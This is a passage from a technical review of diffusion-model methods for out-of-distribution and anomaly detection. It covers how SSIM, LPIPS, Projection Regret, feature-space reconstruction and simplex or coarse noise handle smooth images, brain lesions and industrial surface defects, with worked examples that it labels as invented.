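
SSIM also adjusts for contrast. If the original and the restoration have the same average brightness within a window, the formula for SSIM reduces to

$$1-\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{\text{squared error in the window}}{s_x^2+s_{\hat x}^2+c_2},$$

where the squared error is averaged over the window, and $s_x^2$ and $s_{\hat x}^2$ are the variances of the two images there. In a flat area both variances are small, so a small error should count heavily, much as it does in LPIPS.

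The constant $c_2$ limits this. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) calls it a saturation constant and gives its usual value as $0.03^2 = 0.0009$ for pixel values between 0 and 1. If the original is perfectly flat and the false texture has standard deviation $\tau$, the distance is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+0.0009)$. The distance is therefore close to zero when $\tau$ is much smaller than 0.03, or about 8 grey levels out of 255.

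The table compares this with a textured patch whose detail has a standard deviation of 0.2. The restoration has equally strong detail, with a correlation of 0.5 to the original. These numbers are invented.

| Patch | MSE | 1 − SSIM, usual constant | 1 − SSIM, $c_2=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, false texture 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Flat, false texture 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Flat, false texture 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
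| Textured, half-correlated | 0.0400 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

With the usual constant, SSIM gives the flat patch a smaller distance than the textured one only if the false texture is weaker than about 0.03. Without the constant, the flat patch always has the larger distance. So the constant could cause the reversal only if the false texture is faint, which seems unlikely in restorations where noise nearly obscures the signal.

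SSIM can detect weak noise in flat areas. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) shows a photograph with a checkerboard pattern of plus and minus 6 grey levels, next to a copy with the opposite pattern. A viewer can hardly tell them apart, yet many pixels have an SSIM below zero. The formula predicts this, giving −0.10 for a flat area. In another example, evenly spread noise gives a very low SSIM in all the dark parts of a picture.

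Two other properties of SSIM probably contribute, the first being that a strong edge hides nearby noise. If half a window has a brightness of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, as at the edge of a digit, false texture of 0.05 gives a distance of only 0.03, compared with 0.74 in a flat window. *Understanding SSIM* shows this effect in a noisy rendered scene, where SSIM is close to 1 in a wide band around strong edges although the noise is just as strong there. The standard window is 11 pixels wide (with most of the weight near its centre), so in a 32-pixel crop many windows will include part of a digit. However, the first filters in AlexNet are also 11 pixels wide, so edges may hide some texture from LPIPS as well, which makes them an incomplete explanation for the difference between the two measures.

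The second property concerns the CIFAR-10 images, where the model may fill a hidden patch of grass with convincing grass whose blades are in different places. The original and filled patches are then uncorrelated pixel by pixel. If both have detail of standard deviation 0.2, as in the table, the SSIM distance is 0.99, almost the same as for a complete failure. A flat patch would reach that distance only if the model filled it with false texture of standard deviation 0.28. Removing the constant from SSIM would only make the two distances equal, at 1.00.

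A network trained to recognise objects should measure a smaller difference between two patches of grass, because channels that respond to fine green texture will respond to both. That would lower the LPIPS distance for in-distribution images, while rescaling raises it for smooth ones. Zhang and colleagues provide some support for the lower distance on in-distribution images. They compared SSIM with features from BiGAN, a network trained without labels, and found that the BiGAN features tended to measure correlated noise as a smaller distortion than SSIM did. This would count against an explanation based only on sensitivity to false texture, but it fits one in which learned features are also less sensitive to replaced texture. However, they didn't test inpainted images, and LMD doesn't use BiGAN.

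The constant plausibly explains part of SSIM's failure in flat areas, but probably not all of it. Liu and colleagues' 2023 paper doesn't give the SSIM settings, so the value of 0.0009 is an assumption. Recomputing SSIM on the same restorations with a much smaller constant would show how much the constant matters. If the AUROC rose from 0.329 to only about 0.5, unmatched texture would be the more likely explanation for the remaining failure.

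### House numbers as the training set

LMD is weaker in the direction where simpler methods do well. With SVHN as the training set, its AUROC was 0.914 against CIFAR-10 and 0.876 against CIFAR-100, while a plain autoencoder with pixel error scored 0.981 and 0.980. The rerun by Choi and colleagues gave lower figures for LMD, 0.832 and 0.792.

The autoencoder's success is weak evidence that its score depends on the training data, since its AUROCs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN in the two directions (0.025 and 0.981) add up to 1.01. LMD's add up to 1.91, so its score depends heavily on the training data. LMD still gives many ordinary house numbers a high score, for at least two possible reasons.

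Choi and colleagues blame the mask. They looked at the nine SVHN images with the highest LMD scores and found that the checkerboard sometimes hid the meaningful part of the picture, so the model filled in something else. Nine images chosen for their high scores can show that this happens, but not how often. A breakdown by class in the 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues is partly consistent with this explanation. On SVHN against CIFAR-10, the AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.97 depending on the digit and the type of object. It was relatively low for the digits 3 and 5, which differ mainly in one short stroke that a few hidden squares could cover. But the AUROC was also relatively low when the OOD images showed deer or frogs, which hidden strokes do not explain.

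The other possible reason is LPIPS, which may magnify small errors in smooth images. If it does, it will also raise the scores of house numbers that belong to the training distribution. DDPM-OOD hides no patches, but it also did worse with LPIPS than with pixel error on SVHN against CIFAR-10 (0.923 versus 0.973), so the mask is unlikely to be the only cause.

Scoring LMD's restorations from the SVHN model with pixel error would help to separate the effects of LPIPS and the mask. LPIPS would be the main problem if the AUROC rose to about 0.97, as in DDPM-OOD, and the mask would be if it stayed near 0.9. The 2023 comparison of distance measures did not include a model trained on SVHN.

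## Comparing content instead of pixels: Projection Regret and feature-space reconstruction

A diffusion model can restore most of an image almost perfectly while turning its subject into something else. Choi and colleagues give the example of a model trained on churches that turns a bridge into a church but hardly changes the surroundings, which fill most of the picture. Because the altered area is small, even the LPIPS distance can be lower than for a real church. They call this background bias, where "background" means everything other than the subject, including colour and texture. They designed their 2023 method, Projection Regret, to subtract this bias.

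Pixel error misses house numbers because their backgrounds are easier to restore than the training images. Background bias also affects images whose backgrounds are as hard to restore as the training images, because the subject contributes too little to the total error. The usual test is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, which have similar backgrounds but different subjects.

### Subtracting the background

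Projection Regret adds noise to an image and restores it in one step with a consistency model. At a noise level of about 1.09 (roughly $t = 275$ on the original DDPM schedule), the restored CIFAR-100 and SVHN images often had a different subject but mostly the same background, while CIFAR-10 images changed less.

Let $R_\sigma(x)$ be the restoration of $x$ from noise level $\sigma$, and let $x' = R_{\sigma_1}(x)$ be one such restoration. For a distance $d$, the score is

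$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}\,d\big(x, R_{\sigma_2}(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}\,d\big(x', R_{\sigma_2}(x')\big).$$

The first term is an ordinary reconstruction error. The second is the same error measured on an image the model has already restored, which should have a familiar subject and nearly the same background. Subtracting the second term from the first should leave the change of subject.

In this invented example, the distance is the sum of a background part and a subject part. The church stands among trees, which are hard to restore, and the bridge stands under a plain sky.

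| | Background | Subject | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Bridge | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

The church scores as more anomalous than the bridge on the first term alone. In the second term, the church is still a church, so its value stays the same. The bridge has become a church under the same sky, so the subject part of its value falls to 0.02, and subtracting the second term from the first leaves the difference of 0.08.

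The example assumes that the two parts of the error are additive, that the model gives $x'$ a familiar subject, and that the background of $x'$ is as hard to restore as the original background. If the first restoration smoothed the trees enough to reduce their part of the error from 0.28 to 0.20, the church would also score 0.08 and the method would no longer separate the two images.

With squared error, the assumption about the background fails for smooth images. The earlier Gaussian model shows why. Suppose the consistency model acts like an exact deterministic sampler, which multiplies each noisy coefficient by $\sqrt{h_k}$. Write $a_k$ for the factor $h_k$ at noise level $\sigma_1$ and $b_k$ for the factor at $\sigma_2$. The expected squared coefficient of $x'$ is then

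$$a_k c_k^2 + (1-a_k)L_k,$$

which lies between the image's own value $c_k^2$ and the training variance $L_k$. A blank image therefore gains texture when the model restores it. The leftover noise cancels in the subtraction, and the score becomes

$$S(x)=\sum_k \big(1-\sqrt{b_k}\big)^2(1-a_k)\,(c_k^2-L_k).$$

Training images score zero on average, while missing detail makes the score negative. In the three-coefficient example with both noise levels at 1, the typical image scores 0 and both blank images score about −0.05. The subtraction still ranks the blank images as less anomalous than the typical one, because it compares each blank image with a more textured version of itself.

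### How much the subtraction helps

Choi and colleagues first tried restorations without the subtraction. With squared error, their CIFAR-10 model gave images of house numbers lower scores than CIFAR-10 images. LPIPS did better at all but the lowest noise levels. They then tested the full method and several partial versions, all trained on CIFAR-10. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs, and LMD is the inpainting method of Liu and colleagues.

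| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | LSUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMD, rerun with a consistency model | 0.979 | 0.620 | 0.734 | 0.686 |
| LPIPS, no subtraction | 0.966 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| LPIPS with subtraction | 0.986 | 0.760 | 0.828 | 0.795 |
| Full method, LPIPS | 0.993 | 0.775 | 0.837 | 0.814 |
| Full method, SSIM | 0.328 | 0.629 | 0.650 | 0.620 |
| Full method, the model's own features | 0.917 | 0.734 | 0.865 | 0.815 |

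On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Projection Regret scores 0.775 and LMD scores 0.620, but the subtraction accounts for only part of that difference. Using noise and LPIPS without the subtraction already gave 0.667. The subtraction added 0.093, and summing scores over eight pairs of noise levels added another 0.015.

On SVHN the subtraction added only 0.020, and it did not correct the reversal with SSIM, whose AUROC was almost the same as with inpainting. The subtraction therefore improves a perceptual distance that already ranks smooth images correctly, but does not replace one. Most of its benefit is on images with familiar backgrounds.

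A more direct test of background bias used digits on coloured backgrounds, where the OOD images had the same backgrounds but different digits. Projection Regret scored 0.990, compared with 0.867 for an earlier method that used labels.

Projection Regret's advantage over LMD depends on the datasets. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it scored 0.577 against CIFAR-10, barely above LMD's 0.573, and 0.945 against SVHN, below LMD's 0.968. If background bias were the only obstacle, swapping the roles of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 should change the score less. A model trained on 100 varied classes may restore a CIFAR-10 subject without changing it, which would leave no difference for the subtraction to recover.

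With SVHN as the training set, Projection Regret scored 0.995 against CIFAR-10, while the rerun of LMD scored 0.832. LPIPS therefore does not prevent good detection in this direction. Projection Regret omits LMD's mask and adds the subtraction, and either change could explain the improvement. The subtraction is a plausible cause because it should cancel some of the extra distance that LPIPS gives to ordinary smooth house numbers.

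The method is slow, needing 840 network evaluations per image for each pair of noise levels in the main settings, but a version with 110 evaluations per pair still reached 0.761 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Choi and colleagues chose the noise levels without OOD images by finding those that best separated training images from rotated copies.

### Features from the diffusion model itself

The last row of the table comes from Choi and colleagues' attempt to do without the pretrained network in LPIPS. They added slight noise to the image and its restoration, passed both through the consistency model, and compared the directions of the feature vectors in the model's decoder.

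This distance scored 0.917 on SVHN, so the model's own features close most of the gap between SSIM and LPIPS. They also did slightly better than LPIPS on LSUN. However, the features may partly depend on LPIPS, because the training loss of a consistency model can include it and Choi and colleagues followed the original settings for CIFAR-10.

Javid and colleagues change the noisy image slightly in random directions and measure how strongly an intermediate layer of the denoiser responds. They compute a covariance matrix from the responses and sum its largest eigenvalues to get a sensitivity score, which they combine with the reconstruction error. Two images with the same error can have different sensitivities. They choose the layer by testing how well it separates training images from rotated and flipped copies, so the method needs neither OOD images nor an external encoder. Its average AUROC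 over 12 dataset pairs was about 0.06 higher than that of the strongest earlier method.

### Reconstructing features

A detector can also discard the pixels before it adds any noise. In *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, usually EfficientNet-b4, as an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features. They take feature maps from five stages of the network, average each map over all positions, and join the results into a list of 720 numbers. They then add noise to the lists from the training images and train a small diffusion model to restore them. At test time, an image is probably OOD if the model restores its list poorly.

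Before joining the lists, Yang and colleagues rescale the features from each stage to have mean 0 and variance 1 within each image. This probably matters for smooth images, because if a plain image produces weak activations, the rescaling enlarges them to the usual size, much as in LPIPS. An image then can't get a low error simply because it has little detail, but it can still get one if its features lie along the directions in which the training features vary most.

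The table lists results on SVHN for two encoders and two training sets. The diffusion rows compare the original and restored features by cosine similarity or MSE. The other two methods don't use reconstruction. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the training average, relative to the usual spread in each direction. The nearest-neighbour method measures the image's distance to similar training images.

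| Score | CIFAR-10, EfficientNet-b4 | CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-b4 | CIFAR-100, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, cosine | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.939 | 0.897 |
| Diffusion, MSE | 0.973 | 0.814 | 0.839 | 0.866 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.978 | 0.902 | 0.562 | 0.919 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.544 | 0.878 |

Squared error no longer reverses the ranking when it is computed over EfficientNet features, where it scored 0.973, compared with 0.402 over pixels in DDPM-OOD on the same pair. The encoder matters a great deal, since switching to ResNet50 lowered the score to 0.814. Cosine similarity was less sensitive to the switch.

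The diffusion model's contribution is less clear. On CIFAR-10 with EfficientNet, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.978 without a diffusion model, 0.011 below the best diffusion score. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion model was far ahead with EfficientNet but slightly behind with ResNet50. These comparisons are confounded because the two distance methods use features trained with SimCLR, a label-free method, while the diffusion model uses features from ImageNet classifiers. Running all the methods on the same 720 numbers would separate the effect of the diffusion model from that of the features.

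In another test, Yang and colleagues kept the features fixed and replaced the diffusion model with an autoencoder. The AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN fell from 0.989 to 0.577. When trained on faces, the autoencoder averaged 0.417 against four collections of scenes, nature photographs and textures, while the diffusion model averaged over 0.999. Pretrained features therefore do not guarantee a correct ranking.

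This is weaker evidence for diffusion than it looks. The autoencoder was the same network without its timestep input, and its inner layers were wider than the list of features it had to reproduce. If it received clean features, it could have learned to copy them. A narrower autoencoder, or one trained to remove noise at a single level, would be a fairer comparison.

Working with 720 numbers is also faster than working with pixels. On CIFAR-10, the method processed about 1,000 images a second, compared with 11 for DDPM-OOD. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method's accuracy depends on the encoder's quality.

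### Likelihood over representations

Modeling features instead of pixels can also correct the reversed likelihoods. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images and another on their features from a ResNet-18 classifier. Only the feature model gave house numbers a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

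The SVHN result appears as histograms, with no AUROC. The ResNet-18 was also trained to classify CIFAR-10 images using their labels, so the comparison changes two things at once. The second detector works on features instead of pixels, and it has label information that a detector trained only on unlabelled images lacks.

A different experiment better shows how much the results depend on the encoder. Ding and colleagues used ImageNet as the training set and compared three encoders trained without labels. Averaged over four OOD collections, diffusion likelihood scored 0.638 with MAE, 0.872 with DINO and 0.932 with DINOv2. The nearest-neighbour method scored 0.666, 0.873 and 0.931 on the same features. Switching from MAE to DINOv2 raised the diffusion score by almost 0.3, while replacing diffusion likelihood with the nearest-neighbour method changed the score by less than 0.03 for every encoder.

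With MAE, diffusion likelihood scored only 0.414 against iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. MAE learns by predicting the pixels in hidden patches of an image, so its features may retain more of the low-level detail that misleads pixel models, although the experiment did not test this. DINOv2 did better on average, but some of the 142 million images it learned from may have resembled the OOD images.

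The encoder mattered just as much for microscope images of tissue. Ding and colleagues treated healthy tissue as in-distribution and tumours as OOD. Diffusion likelihood scored 0.894 with Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. The nearest-neighbour method scored 0.884 with Uni and 0.608 with DINO. An encoder that works well on photographs may miss differences that matter to a pathologist.

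The density model can still make a difference. With DINOv2, diffusion models that assigned higher likelihood to held-out ImageNet features also detected OOD images better. With a vision transformer trained on labelled images, diffusion likelihood averaged 0.952 and nearest neighbours 0.925. Nearest neighbours did better with a convolutional ResNet, averaging 0.897 compared with 0.832 for diffusion likelihood. Ding and colleagues suggest that the longer feature lists from convolutional encoders may be harder for the diffusion model to learn.

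A change of coordinates can reverse a likelihood ranking even when it loses no information. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, illustrate this with two points on a line. A simple version uses the density $e^{-x}$ for positive $x$, which is about 0.61 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.14 at $x = 2$. Now describe the same points by $y = 1-e^{-2x}$, which keeps them in order. Dividing the old density by the slope of this function gives

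$$p(y) = \frac{e^{-x}}{2e^{-2x}} = \tfrac12 e^{x},$$

which is about 0.82 at the first point and 3.69 at the second. The less likely point has become the more likely one. Järve and colleagues prove that ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC when the OOD data are spread uniformly over the space. The practical question is therefore whether an encoder produces a space in which that is roughly true. House numbers are nowhere near uniform over the space of pixels.

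Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on features from a ResNet-18 classifier, and its likelihood scored 0.869 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Diffusion likelihood over pixels had scored 0.520 on this pair in Liu and colleagues' tests. The 0.869 is also higher than Projection Regret's 0.775, but the classifier had learned from the training set's labels. Järve and colleagues warn of a related confusion in earlier work, where better features from a changed encoder could be mistaken for a better density estimate.

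A single encoder may not be best for every kind of OOD image. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) trains diffusion models on features from several encoders, because the geometry of each feature space determines which shifts it reveals. The most extreme result among the detectors then determines whether the image is flagged. Users don't have to pick one encoder in advance, but they still have to choose the set.

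### A diffusion model trained on other images

*Zero-Shot Image Anomaly Detection Using Generative Foundation Models* (Abdi, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2025) trains a pixel diffusion model on celebrity faces and uses no feature encoder. It applies the model to other image collections without retraining, which is what "zero-shot" means here. In the "CIFAR-10 against SVHN" test, for example, the model was trained on neither collection.

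For each image, the method measures the error in the predicted noise at many timesteps, giving more weight to areas where the image and the summed noise predictions have a low SSIM. It then summarises the weighted errors and their changes between timesteps in six numbers. A Gaussian mixture fitted to these numbers for CIFAR-10 validation images is used to score how unusual each test image is. An unusually low error can therefore raise an image's anomaly score as much as an unusually high one.

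On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.949 with a model trained on faces and 0.086 with one trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it was 0.994 and 0.001, respectively.

The CIFAR-100 results are hard to believe. An AUROC of 0.001 would require nearly every CIFAR-100 image to look more typical of CIFAR-10 than nearly every CIFAR-10 test image, even though the mixture was fitted to CIFAR-10. Abdi and colleagues also reran Kong and colleagues' diffusion likelihood with the same image preparation, and it scored 1.000 with the ImageNet model and 0.000 with the model of faces. Both methods may have picked up a difference in how the images were prepared, or the shared code may contain an error. Neither explanation has been confirmed, but both are more plausible than a difference in content that only some pretrained models can detect.

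The SVHN result with the model of faces is more credible, because it was still 0.934 without the SSIM weighting, while the CIFAR-100 score fell to 0.527. The method also shows that a high AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN does not require a generative model of CIFAR-10 images. Six statistics from a model of faces are enough if a second model has been fitted to their usual values for CIFAR-10.

The choice of pretraining images then matters as much as the choice of encoder does in the feature-based methods. With the SSIM weighting, pretraining on ImageNet reversed the ranking on SVHN, even though ImageNet is far more varied than a collection of faces and would seem the safer choice. A user without OOD examples would have had no obvious way to discover this before relying on the detector.

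## Smooth defects inside an image: lesions, surface faults and floodwater

The detectors described so far give each image a single score, but a radiologist or a factory inspector usually needs to know where the problem is. Researchers therefore also map the reconstruction error at each pixel. If the model was trained on healthy scans or flawless products, a tumour or a scratch should appear as a bright patch.

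Faint, smooth defects often do not show up in the reconstruction error map. Either the model reproduces the defect with the rest of the image, which leaves the map blank there, or it removes the defect but the resulting error is smaller than its usual errors on healthy detail.

### Why a faint stain survives the noise

The following calculation is not from a published study, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a 32-by-32-pixel stain brightens part of an image by 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a detector adds Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 1$. At a single pixel, the stain shifts the brightness by only 0.2 standard deviations of the noise, which is too little to notice. But averaging over the patch's 1,024 pixels divides the noise's standard deviation by 32, so the stain shifts the average by 6.4 of these smaller standard deviations.

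Two clean images could explain the noisy one: a stained image with ordinary noise, or an unstained image with noise that happens to be brighter in exactly this patch. For a stain of contrast $c$ over $N$ pixels, the noisy image favours the stained version by an average of

$$\frac{c^2N}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{0.04\times 1024}{2} \approx 20.5$$

nats, which are units of natural logarithm. This is a factor of about 800 million. The model removes the stain only if, before seeing the noisy image, it finds the stained version less probable than the unstained one by more than that factor. It might do so if nothing like the stain ever occurs in healthy images. However, healthy tissue also has patches that are slightly lighter or darker than average.

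The model can also fade the stain without removing it. In the earlier Gaussian model of images, the denoiser keeps a fraction $h = L/(L+\sigma^2)$ of each pattern, where $L$ is the pattern's usual variance. If the brightness of a patch this size normally varies by 0.1, then $L = (0.1\times 32)^2 = 10.24$, and the denoiser keeps 91% of the stain. Losing the other 9% changes the patch's brightness by 0.018, which is less than the random error of about 0.03 that the noise leaves in it.

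Adding more noise removes more of the stain, but it removes healthy detail too. A healthy feature of 8 by 8 pixels, such as a fold in the brain's surface, might have a contrast that normally varies by 0.4. Its variance is then $(0.4\times 8)^2$, again 10.24, so the denoiser keeps the same fraction of it. The table leaves out the random part of the error.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Evidence for the stain, in nats | Fraction kept | Error at the stain | Error at the healthy feature |
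|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 0.91 | 0.018 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.72 | 0.056 | 0.112 |
| 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.47 | 0.106 | 0.212 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.181 | 0.363 |

More noise makes the stain visible in the error map, but the healthy fold is always brighter because its error is twice the stain's at every noise level.

### Simplex noise

Early diffusion detectors for brain scans had this problem. Wyatt, Leach and colleagues (*AnoDDPM*, 2022) found that a model using Gaussian noise left large tumours in place. They added noise up to timestep 250, where $\sigma$ is about 0.95 on the original DDPM schedule, close to the first row of the table. They attribute the failure to Gaussian noise hiding coarse structure much less than fine detail, which is the frequency argument already made for whole images.

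Wyatt and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with simplex noise, which computer graphics programs use to generate landscapes. The algorithm places random gradients at the corners of a grid of triangles and interpolates between them, which produces smooth hills and hollows. They added six layers of this noise, each finer than the last and with 0.8 times its amplitude. If each layer doubles the frequency, as is usual, the hills range from about 64 pixels across down to about 2.

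A simplified version of the stain calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at each pixel, as before, but takes a single random value in each block of 8 by 8 pixels. The stain then covers 16 independent values instead of 1,024, so it stands out by 0.8 standard deviations instead of 6.4, and the evidence for it falls from 20.5 nats to 0.3. This assumes that the stain covers whole blocks. An edge that cut through a block would be plainly visible, because the noise is constant within each block. The finer layers of simplex noise help to hide such edges.

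Wyatt and colleagues trained on 100 healthy scans and tested on four slices from each of 22 scans with tumours. Simplex noise raised the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true tumour areas divided by the sum of the two areas, from 0.009 to 0.383. The AUROC for distinguishing tumour pixels from healthy ones rose from 0.601 to 0.863. Of the earlier methods they tested, f-AnoGAN had the highest AUROC, at 0.789.

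The Dice figures depend heavily on the threshold. A pixel counted as tumour if its squared error was above 0.5, which requires a brightness difference of more than 0.7. The stain in the calculation would have a squared error of only 0.04 even if the model removed it completely. The AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is better evidence that the Gaussian model was barely above chance. Both simplex figures may be optimistic, because Wyatt and colleagues chose timestep 250 by searching for the value that worked best on this dataset. In their examples, two large tumours needed very different timesteps.

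Simplex noise also made the restorations worse. In *AnoDDPM* (2022), the model sometimes added a ventricle (a fluid-filled cavity) to a slice where none belonged, and it had trouble with tumours near the folds of the brain, where healthy detail is strong. *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024) reports the same trade-off. Simplex noise gave the best detection of abnormal scans, with an AUROC of 0.708, but restored healthy scans much less accurately than Gaussian noise.

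*Patch2Loc* (2025) raises the theoretical objection that the derivation of DDPM relies on Gaussian noise and may not apply to simplex noise. The network still learns to remove noise of many strengths, which is all the detector needs, but the probability calculations above no longer describe it exactly.

### Coarse noise in brain scans

Kascenas, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection in medical images*, tried a simpler way to make the noise smooth. They drew Gaussian noise on a 16 by 16 grid, interpolated it to the scan's 128 by 128 pixels, and shifted it by a random amount. Each random value then affects an area about 8 pixels across. They compared this coarse noise with ordinary Gaussian noise and simplex noise in diffusion models and denoising autoencoders.

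For MRI, they trained on tumour-free slices from 938 patients and tested on 251 patients with brain tumours. For CT, they trained on 804 scans and tested on 114 with bleeding, tumours or ischaemia, which is damage from a lack of blood. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarise what share of the flagged pixels are truly abnormal as the detector flags more pixels. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of abnormal pixels in the data. That share differs between the MRI and CT data, so their scores are not comparable.

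| Scans | Method | Gaussian noise | Simplex noise | Coarse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | Diffusion, full reconstruction | 0.197 | 0.464 | 0.653 |
| MRI | Denoising autoencoder | 0.325 | 0.723 | 0.833 |
| CT | Diffusion, full reconstruction | 0.312 | 0.623 | 0.573 |
| CT | Denoising autoencoder | 0.233 | 0.611 | 0.693 |

Gaussian noise performed worst in every row, which supports the account in *AnoDDPM* with data from far more patients. Coarse noise usually performed best, although simplex noise performed better for diffusion on CT.

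The autoencoder did better than the diffusion model on both datasets when both models used coarse noise. Unlike the diffusion model, it receives the scan without added noise at test time. A network trained on coarse noise can remove a smooth lesion as if it were part of that noise, whereas one trained on pixel-sized noise has learned to remove grain, which a smooth lesion does not resemble.

In the example reconstructions, the diffusion models tended to erase tumours more thoroughly than the autoencoders, but they also erased normal details such as the folds. This is the same trade-off as in the stain calculation, and it may explain why the autoencoder scored higher. Kascenas and colleagues got a better diffusion result, 0.796 on MRI, by comparing the predicted noise with the noise they had added, without running the full reconstruction.

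A much simpler method, flagging the brightest pixels in a type of MRI scan called FLAIR, scored about the same (0.798) without learning anything about healthy brains. Tumours are often bright on FLAIR, so a high score on this dataset does not show that a detector can find faint ones.

Kascenas and colleagues also inserted artificial spheres between 5 and 50 mm wide into CT scans and found that the best coarseness of the noise did not depend on the sphere's size. However, each sphere was twice as bright as the tissue it replaced, so this test does not cover faint defects either. The researchers expected reconstruction error to work poorly for subtle damage such as ischaemia, because damage that changes the brightness only slightly leaves a small error even when the model removes it.

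### When removing the defect is not enough

Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) tested that limit in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*. They used MRI scans of 800 healthy young adults, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1 and an average of about 0.45 in the brain. In each test slice, they filled a disc of radius 20 pixels with a single shade of grey. They then blurred the original healthy slice to simulate the output of a model that removes the disc perfectly and makes only small errors elsewhere.

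Detection fell sharply for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6, even with slight blurring. Healthy tissue is often this bright, so replacing the disc with it changes the brightness only a little. Blurring produces larger errors at the edges of healthy structures. Because pixels are ranked by error, those edges rank above the disc, however well the model has removed it.

Texture made surprisingly little difference. Meissen and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels inside the disc, which creates a harsh texture but keeps the average brightness. Detection was about as poor as for a flat disc with a brightness of 0.44. Two other distortions, which moved pixels towards or away from the disc's centre, were even harder to detect.

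This suggests that a defect's contrast matters more than its smoothness once the model has removed it. The simulation skips the earlier stage, in which the model either removes the defect or keeps it. Smoothness may matter there, because noise hides texture more easily than overall brightness.

Meissen and colleagues then replaced the simulation with several trained autoencoders and a trained vector-quantised VAE, which produces sharper images. When the models received healthy slices and the disc appeared only in the comparison image, the models with more accurate reconstructions detected it better. When the models received slices containing the disc, the more accurate models reproduced it too. The order therefore reversed for the standard autoencoders, and detection worsened most for the vector-quantised VAE.

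None of these models was a diffusion model, but a diffusion model faces the same choice between keeping healthy detail and removing the defect.

### Which lesions newer models miss

In *MIRTO*, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) tested four newer detectors on scans from 312 patients with brain tumours and found different problems in practice. Two were diffusion models that receive an encoding of the original scan as well as the noisy copy. A third, REFLECT, corrects a compressed version of the scan in one step. These three produce error maps, while the fourth, AnomalyDINO, compares image features with those of healthy scans.

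Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee found that lesion size affected detection by the three error-map methods far more than contrast did. They had expected the methods to detect more lesions when the contrast was higher. The methods found between 91.5% and 99.7% of the large lesions, but at most 12 of the 165 small ones. After accounting for size, contrast had a clear effect for REFLECT and a small one for AnomalyDINO. For one of the diffusion models, an effect appeared in only one of two statistical analyses.

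This result is compatible with the stain calculation, in which a larger stain is harder to remove because more pixels provide evidence for it. The calculation concerns whether the model keeps the defect, while the test measures whether enough of the lesion exceeds a threshold, which is easier when the lesion is large. Many large tumours may also have enough contrast to leave an error even after partial removal. The test shows that low contrast is not the main reason for missed lesions in this dataset.

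Most of the missed lesions produced a weak signal that fell below the detection threshold. Of 472 lesions above a minimum size, each error-map method missed 123 to 137 that scored above the median for healthy tissue in the same brain, and only 9 to 17 that did not. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee describe their results as exploratory because they used the same patients to develop their testing procedure.

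### Surface faults

For industrial images, Wyatt and colleagues showed two examples of damaged leather from a standard collection of product photographs and reported no scores. They lowered the threshold on the squared error from 0.5 to 0.15 for one image and 0.2 for the other.

*SurvAD* (2026) measures in more detail how defects survive reconstruction. It takes an existing diffusion detector, DeCo-Diff, and adds a new way of comparing the input with the restoration. Some defect pixels had "leaked" through the reconstruction, so their error was below the threshold for normal pixels. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the new comparison detected 77.4% of these pixels, up from 75.1%.

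The improvement came mostly from ranking the centre of each defect above the normal pixels around it, rather than from leaked pixels. The error map had a blurred ring of high error around each defect, so it could roughly locate the defect and still rank normal pixels highest. With the new comparison, average precision, a pixel-level measure similar to AUPRC, rose by 0.026 overall but by only 0.005 when *SurvAD* left out normal pixels within 8 pixels of a defect.

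Normal variation causes false alarms in factories, as brain folds do in scans. In *ISP-AD* (2025), a dataset of real and synthetic industrial defects, EfficientAD, which mainly compares neural network features, had a false-positive rate of 0.3%. The rate for the diffusion-based detector DDAD was seven times as high. DDAD's restorations looked good, but it often failed to reproduce pattern variations that the manufacturer allows.

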